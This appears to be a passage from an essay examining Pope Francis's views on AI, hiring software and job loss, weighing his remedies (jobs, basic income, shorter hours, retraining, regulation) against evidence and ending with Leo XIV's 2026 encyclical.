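Francis wanted people to make the decisions. The best evidence that this helps comes from Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya and Bogers compared recruiters and software across 58,765 vacancies. Women were about 70% as likely as men to be among the software's top recommendations. They were 81% as likely as men to hear from a recruiter when recruiters searched alone, and 85% as likely when recruiters looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates. The candidates recruiters contacted, whom they had usually examined most closely, were also a more gender-balanced group than those they only viewed. However, recruiters chose when to use the software, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others.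 Kaya also works for the portal.

Other people have simply followed the machine. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI whose recommendations favored some races. They accepted those recommendations up to 90% of the time. The Danish recruiters may have acted differently because they were responsible for the whole list and did much of the searching themselves. A manager who only approves what the software has chosen is probably not deciding anything in Francis's sense.

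Accountability is also hard to enforce from outside. Many hiring systems are proprietary, so independent researchers cannot test them, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. Courts may force companies to open some of them to scrutiny. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues note, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a major vendor of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, but the judge did not find that they had.

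Suppose developers solve all these problems and produce a perfectly accurate score. Of every 100 applicants with a certain low score, exactly 30 would do the job well. An employer who rejects all 100 makes a sensible bet but also turns away 30 good workers because of how the other 70 would perform. Francis could reply to the objection by saying that removing bias does nothing for those 30, who still need someone who can hear their explanation, take a chance on them and answer for the result.

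Francis did not discuss one difficulty with this reply. An employer with 500 applications for one job cannot interview everyone, and giving the job to one applicant out of mercy means refusing it to another. A tired recruiter who spends ten seconds on a CV also treats the applicant as a set of data. His argument therefore does not rule out scoring applicants, but it gives employers a reason to let them explain themselves and to make a particular person answerable for each rejection.

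The European Union's AI Act treats tools for sorting CVs, screening candidates, monitoring performance and allocating tasks as high-risk, according to the trade site Forkast. High-risk systems require formal assessment and continuing monitoring. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the start of these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

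## The remedies: jobs, income, shorter hours, retraining and regulation

Rules on hiring software help applicants only if there are jobs to apply for. Francis put jobs ahead of every other remedy, most bluntly in 2017, before he had said much about AI.

### "Work for all"

At the Ilva steelworks in Genoa, a union representative asked Francis about "Industry 4.0", the spread of connected and automated machinery in factories. She feared it would bring insecure jobs instead of good ones. In *Encounter with Representatives of the World of Work*, Francis (2017) replied with a story about an educated young woman who spoke several languages. An employer offered her about €800 a month to work 10 or 11 hours a day, or roughly €3.50 an hour for a five-day week. When she hesitated, he told her to look at the line of people behind her.

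Francis expected technology to change work as much as the industrial revolution had, and he wanted people to face this without fear. But he rejected what he called an ideology in which half or two-thirds of workers have jobs and the rest live on benefits. His goal was "work for all", not "income for all". He imagined the state retiring someone at 35 or 40 with a monthly check large enough to support a family. That person has enough to eat, he said, but has no dignity, because "without work, you can survive; but to live, you need work".

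Francis also gave a political reason, based on the first article of the Italian constitution, which founds the republic on labor. He argued that if labor were not the foundation, privilege and unearned income would take its place. In his view, people who live on benefits lose their occupation and part of their standing as citizens.

Francis offered no program for creating jobs and relied mostly on good employers. A true entrepreneur, he said, works alongside the staff and suffers when layoffs are unavoidable, while a speculator is untroubled by them. He remembered a man who wept after morning Mass because bankruptcy would force him to dismiss sixty people. These remarks are the closest he came to a test for employers who automate, which is whether they first looked hard for an alternative. The test would be hard to write into law because an inspector cannot measure an employer's reluctance,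 and workers whose employer passes it still lose their jobs.

### From a basic wage to a basic income

In *Letter of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Popular Movements*, written at Easter 2020 during the first pandemic lockdowns, Francis (2020) suggested considering a "universal basic wage". He was writing to street vendors, recyclers, small farmers and caregivers, many of whom had no legal protection or steady income to carry them through. The wage would "acknowledge and dignify the noble, essential tasks you carry out", so he meant it for people who were already working, although it seemed to be the same check he had rejected three years earlier. Francis had himself worked with *cartoneros*, urban recyclers from the poorest communities, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Remembering Pope Francis’s Call for a Universal Basic Wage*.

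Many readers thought the letter endorsed universal basic income. Andrew Yang, who had just run for US president on that policy, welcomed it on Twitter. Schneck (2020), in *Fair wages are more than a living wage, Pope Francis says*, recalls telling a reporter that the letter's proposal was not exactly what Yang had in mind.

Later that year, though, Francis moved much closer to Yang's position. In his book *Let Us Dream*, he wanted to explore "an unconditional flat payment to all citizens", according to the National Catholic Register's *Is Pope Francis Sympathetic to the Universal Basic Income Concept?*. He thought the payment would help workers change jobs as technology changed and let them refuse terms that trap them in poverty, which the woman in the Genoa line could not do.

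Francis treated basic income as another name for a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose earnings fall below a threshold. The two differ in form but can have the same result. If a government pays every adult €500 a month and taxes all earnings at 25%, someone who earns €1,000 a month pays €250 in tax and gains €250 overall, while someone who earns €2,000 breaks even. A negative income tax could send the first person €250 and the second nothing.

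In the October *Video Message of the Holy Father Francis*, Francis (2021) told the popular movements that a basic income or salary should give everyone in the world access to the most basic necessities. He did not name an amount, but said governments would pay for it through taxes that shared wealth fairly without placing an unbearable burden on the middle class.

Francis did not cite AI as a reason for a *salario básico universal*, literally a universal basic wage, until September 2024. Speaking in Spanish in *Encuentro de los Movimientos Populares* (Francis, 2024), he called for it so that nobody would lack the goods needed for subsistence in times of automation and AI. He also cited informal and insecure work, and called the measure a matter of "strict justice". Independent Catholic News' *Pope repeats call for Universal Basic Income* (2024) translated the term as "income", which is reasonable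 because he attached no job to the payment. The article also called it his proposal, but he had told the movements that it was "your proposal".

His argument from justice was that every fortune depends on many people's work over generations, on public spending on science and infrastructure, and even on the mother who raised an employer's workers. Sharing the proceeds therefore gives people something they are owed. Georgetown University's Berkley Center similarly argues that people who post photos help create the billions that social media companies are worth. Francis said that technology companies must not plunder citizens' data without giving something back. The point applies even better to AI models, since developers train them on the writing of millions of people. Still, the argument supports sharing wealth in general, which a government could do through health care or pensions instead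 of a monthly payment.

### Did he change his mind?

Francis's appeal for a basic income in October 2021 probably did not reflect a change of mind about subsidies. Only two days earlier, Francis (2021), in *Videomensaje del Santo Padre con motivo del 57º Coloquio*, told Argentine business leaders that subsidies could only be temporary help, that nobody can live on them, and that the great goal was to provide varied sources of work. He complained that some people claimed he was proposing a life without effort, and asked how anyone could say that of a man whose family had come from Piedmont eager to work.

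Francis may have varied his emphasis to tell each audience what it wanted to hear, but he can hardly have hoped to keep the two messages apart. A union of informal workers took part in the business leaders' meeting, and America (2021) illustrated its report on the second message with a picture from the first.

He probably saw basic income as minimum support for workers. He told the popular movements that a basic income and shorter hours were "necessary, but of course not sufficient", and that neither would guarantee anyone work. He had already said in Genoa that a check lets people survive but that survival is not enough.

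This reading conflicts with Francis's earlier statement that subsidies must be temporary, because a basic income is permanent. He could have answered that by subsidies he meant money people receive *instead* of working. Someone who gives up a €600 benefit to take a €900 job gains only €300, but someone with a €600 basic income keeps it and gains the full €900 before tax. A basic income would then discourage work less than the benefits he criticized. But he never made this argument, and his speeches don't resolve the conflict.

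### Is there no dignity without work?

When Francis said in Genoa that a person without work has no dignity, he must have meant the dignity of work, because the literal claim contradicts his own belief in intrinsic dignity. He was more careful elsewhere. He told the Argentine business leaders that people without work *feel* that something is missing, and in 2024 he told the popular movements that nobody, "with merits or without", deserves to be looked down on.

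If Francis was describing a feeling, that feeling may depend on the society people live in. Where neighbors judge one another by their jobs, unemployment will be humiliating, but perhaps they could learn to judge differently. Francis partly allowed for this. He called retirement at the right age "an act of justice" and did not suggest that pensioners lose their dignity, although they too live on a monthly check without working.

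The philosopher John Danaher goes much further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that paid work is bad for many people, that the labor market's faults are hard to fix, and that society should welcome the automation of work. He says people could develop skill and find achievement elsewhere, including in games. He does not think this would happen by itself, because machines might also take over solving the problems that make human effort feel important.

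Francis agreed with some of the diagnosis. In Genoa he said that work can exploit, humiliate and kill, and he criticized well-paid jobs that take over a person's whole life. He would have objected to the games. He counted being useful to society and supporting the people one loves among the benefits of work, and even a brilliant chess player does not support anyone by winning. This is a good argument against a life of games, but like his argument in *Laudato Si’* it does not show that people need *jobs*, because someone who looks after a disabled parent is also useful in the way Francis had in mind.

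In a passage from *Let Us Dream* quoted by Angelus News, Francis later rejected the idea that caring for a relative, full-time motherhood and volunteering are not work because they earn no wage. He gave this as a reason to explore basic income. By that definition, the person in his Genoa example who supports a family on a monthly check may well be working, and the check may be what makes the work possible. "Work for all" and "income for all" are then much less opposed than he suggested in 2017.

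### A shorter working day

In October 2021, Francis proposed a basic income, along with shorter working hours so that more people could find jobs. In principle, a company that needs 4,000 hours of labor a week can employ 100 people for 40 hours each or 125 people for 32.

Shorter hours either raise the company's wage bill or reduce each worker's pay. If each of the 100 workers earned €800 for a 40-hour week, the company was paying €20 an hour, or €80,000 a week in all. If it keeps weekly pay at €800 for 32 hours, the hourly rate rises by 25% to €25 and the weekly bill for 125 workers comes to €100,000. If it keeps the hourly rate the same, the bill stays at €80,000 but each worker earns only €640 a week. A basic income of €160 a week would make up the difference, so the two measures can work together, but it would cost taxpayers €20,000 a week for these workers alone.

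The calculation also assumes that the company will need 4,000 hours of work whatever they cost, an assumption economists call the lump of labor fallacy. At €25 an hour, the company might raise its prices and lose customers, or buy the machines that Francis hoped it would do without.

France tried a small version in 1982, when the government cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39. It required employers to maintain the monthly pay of workers on the minimum wage and recommended the same for others. For a worker whose monthly pay did not change, one hour less raised the hourly cost by about 2.6%. *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (Crépon and Kramarz, 2002) compared people who had worked 40 hours with similar people already working 36 to 39. It estimated that between 2% and 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the reform. This was one reform in one country, but its effect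 was the opposite of the one Pope Francis expected from shorter hours.

He appealed instead to history, noting that nineteenth-century laborers worked 12, 14 or even 16 hours a day and that "nothing collapsed" when they won the eight-hour day. That is true, and a good answer to anyone who thinks shorter hours will ruin the economy, but it does not show that they create jobs.

AI could make the shorter week affordable by raising output per hour. If output per hour rises by 25%, the original 100 workers can do in 32 hours what used to take them 40, and the company can pay them the same €800 without raising its costs. The existing staff then get the gain as free time, but the company has no reason to hire the other 25 people.

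Francis valued free time, and said in Genoa that without days of rest even well-paid work becomes slavery. The value of free time is a better argument for a shorter week than job creation, because it holds even if employers hire no one new.

### Retraining

In June 2024, Francis urged the Centesimus Annus foundation to promote retraining and to devise measures for moving people "displaced by AI to other roles". He left the details, including who should pay, to his listeners.

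Retraining works only if there are other jobs worth having. Few of the call center workers who end up in lower-paid sales and clerical jobs would call the move a success. Retraining also does little for the young people in the American payroll studies, since beginners who can't get hired have no old job to retrain from. They need employers to keep offering first jobs. Francis had been concerned about the young for years. In June 2017, a month after the Genoa visit, he called for a "new social contract for labour" between the generations, the Italian Catholic news agency SIR reported.

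In the same address to the foundation, Francis asked whether AI was meant to serve people's needs or to enrich "a few technological giants". He wanted regulation and financial incentives to limit their power. Who profits from AI also matters for retraining, because a company that keeps most of the gains from automation can afford courses that a laid-off clerk usually cannot.

### Ethical design and a treaty

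Francis used the word "algor-ethics" for building ethical values into algorithms from the design stage on. In the peace message, he wanted this to start with research and continue through testing, production, distribution and marketing. The designers of a hiring tool, for example, would decide how to treat career gaps before any employer installed it, and would check the results afterwards.

The best-known attempt to put this into practice is the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and the Italian government. Signatories promise to follow principles such as transparency, impartiality and accountability, but signing is voluntary and there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

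Francis wrote in the peace message that nobody should simply presume that designers will act responsibly. He wanted public bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the people affected. He also asked countries to adopt a "binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI, and to listen to the poor and powerless when drawing up the rules.

The nearest equivalent is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, but a signatory is not bound until it ratifies. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national defense and gives governments considerable freedom in how they handle private companies, which employ most workers. The European Union's AI Act will be stricter about hiring software once its delayed requirements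 take effect.

All of these measures address Francis's fear that people will be judged by data better than his fear that workers will be replaced. A regulator can require a company to explain why its software rejected an applicant. But transparent, impartial and reliable software can replace a billing department just as well as software without those qualities, and probably better. To protect those jobs, a government would have to regulate layoffs or tax what companies save by automating, and Francis did not ask for the treaty to include either measure.

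### What Leo XIV kept

Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, giving the Church's teaching on AI the weight of an encyclical for the first time. On jobs he stayed close to Francis. He described protecting employment as a "general rule", a useful phrase because it allows for exceptions and suggests that employers should have to justify replacing people. A mining company that sends machines into its most dangerous tunnels has a good case, and a much stronger one than a profitable company that dismisses its clerks to please investors.

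A critic writing on the website Catholic Stand thinks Leo gave this rule too thin a religious basis. In an essay that shares the encyclical's title, *Magnifica Humanitas*, the critic points out that Genesis presents work first as service to God and only secondarily as labor for pay. Leo writes about people giving themselves to others, the critic says, but never connects this with their work. The critic fears that people who lose their work will also lose the place where they form an identity, and will turn to the transhumanist ideologies that Leo warns against.

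Leo could have found the missing connection in what Francis told steelworkers in Genoa. Francis reminded them that Moses was tending sheep when God called him and that the first disciples were fishing, and he described fields and factories as altars. This theology is richer, but the more closely a pope ties a person's identity to work, the harder it becomes to tell someone replaced by a machine that they have lost nothing essential.
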